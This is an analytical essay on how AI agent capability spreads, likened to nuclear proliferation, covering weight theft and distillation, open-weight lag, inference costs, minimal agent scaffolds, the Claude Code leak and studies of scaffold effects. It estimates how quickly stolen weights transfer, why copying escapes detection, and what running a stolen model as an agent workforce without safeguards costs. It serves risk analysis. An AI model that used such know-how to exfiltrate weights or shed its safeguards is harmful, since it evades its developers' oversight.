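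Stealing weights from a company that keeps them private is harder, but the size of the file is not much of an obstacle. Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model, has about 1.1 trillion weights. Stored at one byte each, they take up 1.1 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. A connection that carries one gigabit per second could transfer them in under two and a half hours. (A leak of scaffold code, such as the source of Anthropic's Claude Code, exposes no weights at all.)

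Companies can make model weights harder to steal by limiting who has access and watching for large outgoing transfers. Nuclear inspectors check for missing material by comparing how much should be present with how much is there. That method doesn't work for weights, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so a count of the known copies would show nothing missing. California's SB 53 requires companies to report the theft of model weights, as GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* notes, but they can report only the thefts they have noticed.

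Distillation requires a very large number of answers from the stronger model, but not access to its weights. In September 2026 Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, according to Constantin, and OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning. Kratsios had already accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3.

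The answers are cheap compared with a training run. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If each of the 23 million answers had 2,000 tokens, and a million tokens cost $25, the whole collection would cost:

23 million × 2,000 / 1 million × $25 ≈ $1.2 million

If the answers were ten times as long, the bill would be about $12 million, still less than a twentieth of the cost of the $270 million run. The prices and lengths are assumptions, but they would have to be badly wrong for distillation to be expensive.

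Distillation is only a partial substitute for training, because the copying developer must still train or obtain a capable model to learn from the answers. This is a bit like starting an enrichment program with reactor fuel, which saves much of the work but still requires centrifuges. The supply of answers is also not guaranteed. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed the company down, and Moonshot has reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta because those from OpenAI and Anthropic had become harder to copy.

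### How long a lead lasts

If weights spread this easily, a developer's lead should be short. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lead by finding the day when a public closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

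The size of the gap depends partly on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The gap has since grown by 29 days, although the model has not changed, and it will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model.

How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier also depends on the skill and on the test used to measure it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months as of October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a somewhat shorter lag for earlier models, after a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the lag was roughly twice as long on benchmarks with private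 questions as on those with public ones.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open-weight model | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
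| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The three-month figure is probably low for difficult new work. Developers can train on public test questions, sometimes by accident, which raises scores more than ability. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. An estimate of how long a company could hold an ability alone should include that hidden period as well as the lag.

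A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. Epoch AI found that the four-month average lag it measured equaled 8 points on its index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, one of the models behind AISI's estimate. CAISI judged that it probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still "significantly less capable" than the best closed American models. This is compatible with AISI's estimate of a lag of months, because closed models improve a great deal in half a year.

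Uranium enriched to 90 percent was good enough for a bomb in 1945 and still is, but last year's best AI model is no longer the best. Klyman and Piliero list this among the differences between nuclear weapons and AI, noting that the advantages of AI do not plateau. Anyone who needs to match the strongest model therefore faces a scarcity that returns with each new release, while someone who needs a model for one particular task only has to wait until one is available.

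Models behind the frontier may already be capable of some dangerous tasks. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, using fixes that developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The model was half a year behind the frontier in cybersecurity.

The short lag also qualifies the claim that computing power is the scarce input. MiniMax and Zhipu together had less than a tenth of Anthropic's computing budget in 2025, yet Zhipu's models in 2026 were only months behind the frontier. Reaching a capability first seems to require far more chips than matching it later. Building nuclear weapons also became cheaper once everyone knew which methods worked, but each new state still had to make its own fissile material.

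### Running the copies

Someone who copies a model's weights still needs chips to run them. A bomb no longer needs centrifuges once its core is finished, but a model needs chips whenever it runs, so the supply of chips limits both the training and the use of AI.

Ergo, for example, has 1.1 trillion weights, which take up 1,100 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so fourteen chips would just hold the weights. In practice an operator would use two servers with eight chips each, which leaves about 180 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the sixteen chips cost $960 a day.

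One copy of the weights can serve several agents at once, because the chips can process many requests together. If the 16 chips produce 2,000 tokens a second in total and a busy agent uses 50 a second, one copy supports 40 agents.

| Agents working at once | Copies of the weights | Chips | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16 | $960 |
| 40 | 1 | 16 | $960 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 400 | $24,000 |
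| 100,000 | 2,500 | 40,000 | $2.4 million |

A small company or a well-funded criminal group could afford the first two rows. The workforce in the last row needs nearly as many chips as the training run in the earlier example and costs nearly $900 million a year to run. An operator who got the weights for free would save the $270 million training cost but would still have to pay the far larger cost of running the workforce.

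These numbers could be off by a good deal. Storing each weight in half a byte would halve the memory, usually with some loss of quality, and newer chips hold more and work faster. Long tasks need more memory per agent, which would lower the figure of 40. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. The hardware needed for any fixed level of ability keeps shrinking, so the need for inference compute, like the lead in weights, delays the spread of a given ability but doesn't stop it.

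For the newest and largest models, though, chips will probably stay scarce for some time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. Someone who stole a frontier model would have to compete with everyone else for the chips to run it.

Whether this protects anyone depends on how many agents the harm requires. With 750 H100s, the American threshold, the example training run would take 16 years, but the same chips could run 46 copies of Ergo, enough for about 1,800 agents. That is more than enough to write browser exploits, though too few to replace the staff of a large company.

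## How hard is it to build the software that turns a model into an agent?

Anyone with a model and the chips to run it still needs a scaffold, the software that lets the model act. A useful one takes about 100 lines of code. Companies also offer scaffolds with hundreds of thousands of lines, so how hard a scaffold is to build depends on what the extra code is for.

### The loop

In *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues write an agent in about 60 lines of Python. Its core is a loop:

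```
history = instructions + goal
repeat:
    reply = model(history)
    add reply to history
    command = the command marked in reply
    if command is "exit": stop
    result = run(command)
    add result to history
```

The tutorial's sample goal is to fix a ValueError in a file called main.py. Python raises this error when a program receives a value it can't use, such as a word where it needs a number. Suppose main.py adds up a list of prices, and someone has typed one of them as "1,299".

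The scaffold sends the model its instructions and the goal. The model replies with a sentence of explanation and a command to run main.py. The scaffold finds the command by the marks around it and passes it to the shell, the part of a computer that carries out typed commands. The shell returns an error because line 12 could not turn "1,299" into a number. The scaffold adds the reply and the error to the history and sends everything to the model again.

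This time the model replies with a command to display main.py. Its third command rewrites line 12 to remove commas from the prices. Its fourth reruns the program, which now prints a total, and its fifth is "exit".

The scaffold contains nothing about Python, prices or debugging. The plan to reproduce the error first and check the repair afterwards came from the model. With another goal, the same loop could rename photos or install software. In a guide to building an agent in 131 lines, O'Reilly writes that access to the shell turns a coding agent into a general-purpose one, and warns that such an agent could also delete every file on the machine.

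Real runs often go wrong in small ways. For example, a model may open an interactive text editor, which then hangs waiting for keystrokes. Lieret and colleagues stop any command still running after 30 seconds and add the error message to the history so that the model can try something else. They handle badly formatted replies in much the same way. In both cases, the scaffold only has to report the problem for the model to solve.

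A more serious weakness is that the scaffold resends the whole history every time. If the history starts at s tokens and each step adds g more, then over n calls the model reads:

tokens = n·s + g·n(n − 1)/2

The simple loop suits short tasks much better than long ones. With 2,000 tokens at the start and 1,000 more per step, a 20-step repair takes 230,000 tokens, or about 70 cents at an assumed $3 per million. A 200-step job takes 20.3 million tokens and costs about $61, nearly 90 times as much for ten times as many steps. Providers usually charge less for text they have just processed, which would lower both bills. By the end of the longer job, the history is also about 200,000 tokens long, more than some models can process at once.

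### mini-SWE-agent

The closest AI counterpart to the Nth Country Experiment is mini-SWE-agent, which a team from Princeton and Stanford released in 2025 and which has the same design as the tutorial. According to the project's page, *mini-swe-agent*, the core is 100 lines of Python, and about 100 more connect the model, run the commands and start the program. The model's only tool is a command shell. Each command runs in a new shell, so a change of folder does not carry over to the next command. Running commands separately makes it easy to put the agent inside a container, a sealed-off environment where it can do little damage.

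The 100 lines leave out a good deal of supporting code. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven scaffolds and put mini-SWE-agent's full source at roughly 5,000 lines. Mini-SWE-agent also uses an outside library to communicate with different companies' models.

The team tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. According to SWE-bench, human reviewers checked that each problem had a clear description, correct tests and enough information to solve it. The agent receives the description and the project's code, and must change the code so that the tests pass.

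In July 2025 the SWE-bench team announced that mini-SWE-agent, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, had solved 65 percent of 500 problems. Anthropic had reported 72.7 percent for the same model with its own scaffold, a figure that also appears in Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*. The difference is about 38 problems.

Anthropic's scaffold for that test was probably small too. Its benchmark scaffold for an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, included a tool that replaces a passage in a file only if the passage occurs exactly once. The software company Bloop got 71 percent from Sonnet 4 with just two tools, both of which Anthropic had trained the model to use. Bloop did best after removing its custom tools, according to its *Scoring 71% on SWE-bench Verified in half the steps*. A second familiar tool may therefore account for most of the gap, although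 companies ran these tests themselves and a difference of a point or two could be chance.

Better models have since raised the scores much more than that. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, mini-SWE-agent reached 74 percent using essentially the same loop. Anthropic reported 81.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. AI has now largely solved the benchmark, so the scores are no longer much use for telling good agents apart.

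The same team's first scaffold, SWE-agent, had special tools for viewing and editing files. A year later the developers found that stronger models no longer needed most of them. A stronger model allows a simpler scaffold, just as highly enriched uranium allows the simple gun design.

Mini-SWE-agent is weaker evidence of what newcomers can do than the Nth Country Experiment is, because its developers had already created SWE-bench and SWE-agent, whereas Livermore deliberately chose physicists who had never designed a bomb. But mini-SWE-agent is a working program, and Livermore's physicists produced only a paper design.

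Others have built scaffolds without a large team. Zechner (2025) describes writing one called Pi in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*. Besides the loop, he needed code to connect to several companies' models and to display the results. Pi later became the core of OpenClaw, a popular personal assistant.

The developers of all eleven scaffolds that Barbaste and colleagues studied wrote their own loops, even though ready-made agent frameworks exist. Barbaste and colleagues also offer a 90-line example, which adds file tools, a way to summarize long histories and a $5 limit per run. They conjecture that it would match mini-SWE-agent's score but did not run it.

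### What half a million lines do

Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial scaffold, had about 512,000 lines of code when its source leaked on 31 March 2026, according to the security firm Trend Micro. A community analysis, *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026), counted about 163,000, so the size depends on what one counts. Even the lower figure is more than 30 times the length of mini-SWE-agent's full source.

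*Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces a request to fix a failing test through the code and finds the same simple loop at the center. It cites a community estimate that 1.6 percent of the code is decision logic, which would be about 8,000 lines. The table lists the main parts of the rest, with a rough judgment of whether an agent needs each one in order to work unattended.

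| Part | What it does | Needed for unattended work? |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Up to 54 built-in tools, for jobs such as editing files and fetching web pages | Mostly no, since a shell can do many of the same jobs less conveniently |
| Permissions | Seven modes, which range from asking the user about most actions to asking about very few | Not to finish the task, but to limit damage |
| Memory | Five ways to shorten the history, plus notes that last between sessions | Yes, on long tasks |
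| Recovery | Retries after errors, and a switch to another model if the first fails | Useful on long tasks |
| Interfaces | Versions for the terminal, desktop, browser and code editors | No |
| Subagents | Hands part of a job to another run of the loop, which returns only a summary | Only if the work divides well |
| Extensions | Connects outside services and users' own rules | Only if the task depends on them |

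Permissions are the hardest to judge. Liu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93 percent of permission requests, which suggests that many people click without reading. Claude Code therefore has other protections, including rules that forbid certain actions, a separate model that assesses risky ones, and limits on what shell commands can reach. A company needs protections like these if it leaves an agent alone with its files overnight, but a criminal running an agent on someone else's computer can do without them.

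In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka argues that in many real applications the scaffold matters as much as the model, and that this helps explain why Claude Code can seem far more capable than the same model in a chat window. But a chat window has no loop for running commands, so his example is good evidence that a model needs a scaffold to work as a coding agent, but much weaker evidence that the scaffold has to be large.

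Barbaste and colleagues suspect that the first few parts of a scaffold help a great deal and that later additions mostly improve safety and convenience. They ran no benchmarks, and only controlled comparisons could confirm their suspicion.

Companies' decisions are mixed evidence about how much scaffolds are worth. OpenAI and Google published the source code of their scaffolds, Codex and Gemini CLI, but kept the weights of their best models private, presumably because they thought the scaffolds were safer to give away. However, Google is replacing Gemini CLI with a closed product, and in June 2026 SpaceX announced that it would buy Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, for $60 billion. That price also covers customers, data and engineers, so the scaffold code alone is worth less.

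### The leak as a natural experiment

The Claude Code leak quickly made a leading scaffold available to anyone. Anthropic had mistakenly packaged the software with a source map, a file that translates the scrambled code a company publishes back into readable code. Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain startup, decoded it and posted the result online, according to *Inside Claude Code*. People copied the code on GitHub more than 40,000 times before Anthropic could remove it. There were more than 8,000 takedown requests, according to pete-builds, a page of personal notes.

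Other developers soon began rewriting it. A project called Claw Code had a basic Python version within about two days, followed by one in Rust, another programming language. Barbaste and colleagues report that the project collected about 100,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, within days. According to the project's page, *Claw Code*, its developers built the Rust version using oh-my-codex, an add-on for OpenAI's coding agent. Because existing agents can write much of the next scaffold, the number of lines is a poor guide to how much work people did.

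Claw Code's stars show interest in it, but not that it worked as well as the original. Its first version reproduced the general architecture, and its developers were still promising a much more capable version. Users also need access to a model, usually through a paid account with a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Without a model, the code is of little use, as Libya's warhead documents were without an enrichment plant.

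Established scaffolds came to resemble Claude Code as well. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions from April and July 2026 and found that by July, Codex had adopted Claude Code's names for "hooks", the points where users can insert their own checks, and another scaffold, OpenHands, had adopted Claude Code's plugin format. But Anthropic had already documented hooks and plugins for its users, so rivals could have copied these without the leak.

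*From Translation to Superset* (2026) is a likelier case of borrowing. It describes a Python version of Codex whose QueryEngine and StreamingToolExecutor components share names with components in Claude Code's source. The developers used benchmarks to guide their work, but comparing the Python version with the original Codex cannot isolate what any borrowed parts contributed.

Nobody appears to have measured whether the leak made other models better agents. A simple test would be to run the same open-weight model on the same tasks, once in its usual scaffold and once in Claw Code. The leak is good evidence that a scaffold's design can spread within days, but without such a test it isn't good evidence that the design gave anyone a better agent. Any gain could well be small, because several rival scaffolds were already public and some of Claude Code's features depend on Claude models.

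### The price of a test

A scaffold's developers can find out whether their design works far more easily than a bomb's designers can. After nearly three years, the Livermore physicists had only a hypothetical test of their design, and South Africa had to wait about two years for the uranium for its first device. A full test would also have destroyed fissile material that a small centrifuge plant would need a year to replace.

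Lieret and colleagues, by contrast, test each part of their scaffold as soon as they write it. They check that the model is connected by asking it to roll a 20-sided die, and they check the code that finds commands in the model's replies by running it on a sample reply. Both tests take seconds. A complete 20-step run takes a little over three minutes if each step lasts ten seconds, and it costs about 70 cents by the earlier calculation. At that price, running all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified would cost about $350, and an operator can run many at the same time.

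These tests are cheap partly because developers can rent the model. Like a bomb designer, they need the scarce material, but only for minutes at a time, and they don't use it up. A team without access to a capable model would also have trouble testing its scaffold.

Quick tests also make tacit knowledge easier to acquire. A new weapons designer needs years of practice, but someone learning to build scaffolds can make a mistake, read the run's history to see what went wrong, and try again many times in an afternoon.

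Rare faults are still expensive to find. If an agent deletes the wrong files once in every 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. That would cost about $2,000 for the 20-step repair but more than $180,000 for the 200-step job. A small team can learn within a day whether its scaffold works, but learning whether the agent is safe to run unsupervised may take far more time and money.

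## How much of an agent's performance comes from the scaffold?

Barbaste and colleagues suspect that most of a scaffold's benefit comes from its first few parts. Researchers can test this by running one model in several scaffolds on the same tasks. Some teams that did so in 2026 found almost no difference between scaffolds, while others found gaps of more than 20 percentage points or hundredfold differences in cost. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the teams' choices of baseline and model, and from whether they measured success or cost.

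### From no scaffold to a simple one

An early attempt to put a number on the value of scaffolds came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted to compare very different ways of improving a finished model, so they converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the enhancement:

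CEG = C′ / C

C is the compute used to train the enhanced model, and C′ is the training compute a model would need to get the same score without the enhancement. Suppose a scaffold raises a model's score from 40 to 55 percent. If a model trained with five times the compute would score 55 percent without the scaffold, the gain is 5.

They estimated that an agent scaffold called LATS improved performance on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, by as much as a more than tenfold increase in training compute would. Ten times the compute of the $270 million training run in the earlier example would cost about $2.7 billion, whereas LATS needs no extra training. But LATS used about 80 times as much inference compute per problem, so higher running costs offset some of the saving on training.

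These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published results in which a smaller model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it. The baseline for LATS was also a model that answered after seeing a few examples, so the tenfold gain measures the step from no agent to an elaborate one. It is weak evidence of how much an elaborate scaffold improves on a simple one.

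Even a small fault in a basic scaffold can hide most of a model's ability. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the model GLM 5.1 on 350 software problems through the personal assistant OpenClaw. The model solved 19.3 percent of the problems when it had to write its changes as a patch, a text listing the lines to change. It solved 71.2 percent when it edited the files directly and the test software identified the changes.

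The model was the same both times. With the first setup, the test software couldn't apply 69.1 percent of the patches, because a patch fails if it has a wrong line number or a missing line break. This shows that a scaffold needs a reliable way to edit files, but it doesn't show that a good scaffold is hard to build, since a programmer who saw that many patches fail would soon look for the reason.

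### Commercial scaffolds against simpler ones

In February 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the commercial scaffolds Claude Code and Codex with its own. It measured each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so an agent with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in twenty minutes.

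To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. It has roughly this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and k sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and k is 1, the agent completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks.

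METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, the kind of simple loop described earlier. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the top-rated action.

METR used bootstrap samples to check how much the results depended on chance. Each sample redraws the results at random, so some count more than once and others drop out, and METR then recalculates both horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, so the two were about even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent, so Triframe probably did somewhat better. Neither difference is statistically significant, because the usual standard requires one side to win at least 97.5 percent of the samples.

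These percentages show how certain the order is, not how large the gap is. METR concluded only that the difference is probably not huge.

Only the Opus 4.5 comparison is between a commercial scaffold and a simpler one. Codex is close to a simple loop, and Triframe, the scaffold it was compared with, is more elaborate. METR's preliminary results also suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 does better in Triframe.

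METR's tests may also underrate commercial scaffolds, because people mostly use them while checking on the work and METR's tasks involve no user. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, as if a user were present. A shortage of tokens is less likely to explain the scaffolds' results, since Claude Code's time horizon barely changed when METR raised its budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens.

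Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, reached a similar result with better controls. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode (an open-source scaffold with many features), and repeated some runs with nothing changed. Repeats are important because a model's output is partly random, so an agent may solve a problem once and fail it the next time. Other researchers had found that scores from ten runs of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified could differ by up to 6 points.

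On the 45 hardest problems, swapping the scaffold typically changed the outcome for 13 percent, as did rerunning the same scaffold. Swapping the model changed the outcome for 26 percent.

Four of the models also tried 447 easier problems. Averaged over the four, scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were 0.2 points apart, and Liu and Han could rule out an average difference of more than 2 points. For individual models, they could rule out only differences above 5 points.

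They also tested Claude Opus 5 in altered versions of Claude Code. Removing the file-editing tools, removing the shell, or using a year-old version each changed the score by at most one problem in 45. This supports Barbaste and colleagues' suspicion, at least for short coding jobs and a strong model.

There were exceptions, and they didn't all favor the same scaffold. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower with OpenCode than with the other two scaffolds on the easier set, probably because OpenCode doesn't ask a model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit. This ended 34 attempts, of which 33 failed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent on the hard set, though its scores with the two were within 2 points of each other on the easier set.

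### Why some studies find large gaps

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the model when the models are about equally capable. They tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. The table gives the percentage solved.

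| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Moving from the minimal to the full scaffold added 8.5 to 13 points. The best and worst models were only 2.5 to 5 points apart when they used the same scaffold.

The study's design made this outcome likely. Zhang and colleagues chose the models for their similar scores on a public leaderboard, and they built the minimal scaffold without retries, checks or any way to shorten the history. They also stopped every run after 50 steps. In Liu and Han's study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took about 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent on hard problems, so a limit of 50 favors a scaffold that wastes fewer steps.

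Zhang and colleagues also report that the ranking of two models reversed between scaffolds in six of nine comparisons. Three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a point, which is one attempt in 200.

They also cite much larger gaps from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project that runs many models in more than one scaffold. On a small subset of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 percent of the tasks in SWE-agent but 34 percent in HAL's general-purpose scaffold. For GPT-5, the figures were 46 and 12 percent.

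Vals AI, a company that tests models, reported that the same two models solved 70 and 69 percent of the full SWE-bench Verified set with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold with one tool. HAL used a small subset and different settings, but mini-SWE-agent did at least as well as the better scaffold in HAL's comparison. The large gaps therefore show mainly that HAL's general-purpose scaffold was bad at coding.

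A simple loop can also be set up badly. Epoch AI uses one to run SWE-bench Verified, and the scores rose significantly after it upgraded the scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026. Because it changed all three together, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the scaffold.

Zheng and colleagues ran seven scaffolds with three models, three times each, and found substantial gaps between the scaffolds even with their full setup. The best scaffold beat the worst by about 10 points with GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and by 24.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash, the weakest of the three models.

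GenericAgent, which its developers designed to save tokens, was the worst scaffold each time. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, running it on all 350 problems cost $12, compared with $36 for the most successful scaffold. Without GenericAgent and a variant of it, the gaps shrink to roughly 4, 6 and 10 points. These gaps are still larger than Liu and Han found on average, perhaps because these scaffolds are general assistants rather than coding tools.

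*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that stronger models don't always depend less on their scaffolds. GAIA tests general assistant work, such as searching the web and reading files. Starace ran five models in ReAct and in two scaffolds that make a plan first. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 did worst in ReAct, and the gap between its best and worst scaffolds was 28 points, or 14 points when attempts affected by a software fault are included. The gap for GPT-5.5 was about 6 points.

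Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that the strongest models would have the smallest gaps. But Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models, gained the most on the harder tasks. The tools may explain part of the gap, since ReAct had a web browser while the planning scaffolds had a search tool. The result is still a reason for caution about extending findings from coding to other kinds of work.

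### When the model runs out of room

A scaffold can compensate for a small context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Lewis (2026) tested this in *Same Model, Different Harness* with two versions of one scaffold. The plain version sent the model the whole history and stopped when the window was full. The managed version shortened old tool results as the window filled, and prompted the model to change course if it kept repeating a failed command.

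Lewis ran both versions with Qwen3.6-35B on the same 169 problems from SWE-bench Verified, using three window sizes.

| Context window (tokens) | Solved, plain version | Solved, managed version |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

Better management of the agent's history raised the number of solved problems by two thirds with the smallest context window, but gave no gain with the largest. The plain version with the largest window solved many more problems than the managed version with the smallest, so managing the history only partly made up for a small window.

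Some of the gain remained with the large window on FeatureBench, another set of coding problems. The model's code passed an average of 31 percent of a problem's required tests, up from 24 percent, though each version fully solved only five problems. Lewis ran each combination once, so small differences may be due to chance.

The result probably doesn't extend to much longer jobs. At 1,000 new tokens per step, a history that starts at 2,000 tokens fills even the largest of these windows after about 260 steps. After that, the scaffold again has to select what goes into the model's context.

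### Cost is a different question

In *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used HAL's data on 18 models to compare how much scaffolds and models affect performance at a given price. They report that scaffolds explained more of the variation than models did.

They began with a regression, a formula fitted to the data, that used only price and benchmark:

logit(accuracy) = a + b · log(price) + benchmark effect

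The logit is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of tasks the agent completes. It gives more weight to improvements near the top of the scale, so going from 94 to 95 percent counts about five times as much as going from 50 to 51. The benchmark effect accounts for some tests being harder than others.

This formula had an adjusted R² of 0.519. R² is the share of the variation in scores that a formula accounts for, and the adjusted version penalizes each extra variable. Gundlach and colleagues then added a separate effect for each model, which raised the adjusted R². Adding a separate effect for each scaffold instead raised it more.

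This evidence is about value for money, not about which choice gives the highest score. Better models usually cost more to use, so the price term captures some of the effect that would otherwise be attributed to the models.

The result also depends on the baseline. Most comparisons in the data are between HAL's general-purpose scaffold and one made for a particular benchmark. If the general-purpose scaffold is poor, the measured gain from switching to another will be large. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that the other scaffolds would have looked even better against a baseline without tools. Those scaffolds would presumably have looked less impressive against a well-built simple loop.

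Their largest cost difference comes from CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results. For each scaffold, they worked out the lowest price at which any model reached a given accuracy. At some levels of accuracy, one scaffold was about 100 times cheaper than another. They estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so this difference would equal two years of progress. But the cheapest model at a given accuracy may differ between scaffolds, so some of the saving may come from switching to a cheaper model.

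*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. For a given model, success rates differed between scaffolds by at most 8 percentage points, and most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. But one scaffold, OpenCode, used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, Goose.

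That ratio is doubtful. With the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose reported 28,142 tokens per solved task and solved about half the tasks, or roughly 13,000 tokens per attempt. Attempts averaged 18 turns, so each turn used little more than 700 tokens. A scaffold that sends the model its instructions and history on every turn would normally use several thousand. Goose's count may have left out most of this repeated text, which OpenCode's count included. Vats and Golev say that differences in how tokens were counted could explain the gap, but they still consider the ratio sound.

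Liu and Han calculated each run's cost from the tokens it used and the model maker's list prices, and found smaller differences. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard problems, the most expensive scaffold cost 8 percent more than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, it cost three to four times as much, and any gain in problems solved could be due to chance.

Part of the difference is the text that a scaffold sends with every step. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three scaffolds, because it took more steps than Claude Code and never shortened its history.

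Vals AI's figures suggest that commercial scaffolds can save money without improving the score.

| Model | Scaffold | Solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 |

If these savings come from using less compute, they also let a fixed supply of chips do more work. With a scaffold that needed a third of the inference compute per problem, the same chips could finish about three times as many problems, though no single agent would be more capable.

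### The same scaffold with better models

The model's contribution is easiest to see when the scaffold stays the same. Vals AI ran successive models in the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, on SWE-bench Verified until September 2026, when it retired the test, which models had largely solved.

| OpenAI model | Solved | Anthropic model | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.0% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% |
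| GPT-5.1 | 69.8% | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.8% | Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | | |

Within about a year, newer models raised OpenAI's score by 27 points and Anthropic's by 21. The share of problems left unsolved fell by about seven eighths in both cases.

The SWE-bench team's own runs give similar scores for the older models, with Opus 4.5 at 76.8 percent and GPT-5.2 at 72.8 percent in February 2026 (Willison 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). The scaffold changed a little over time, and the team warns that scores from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable, because version 2 changed how the model gives its commands.

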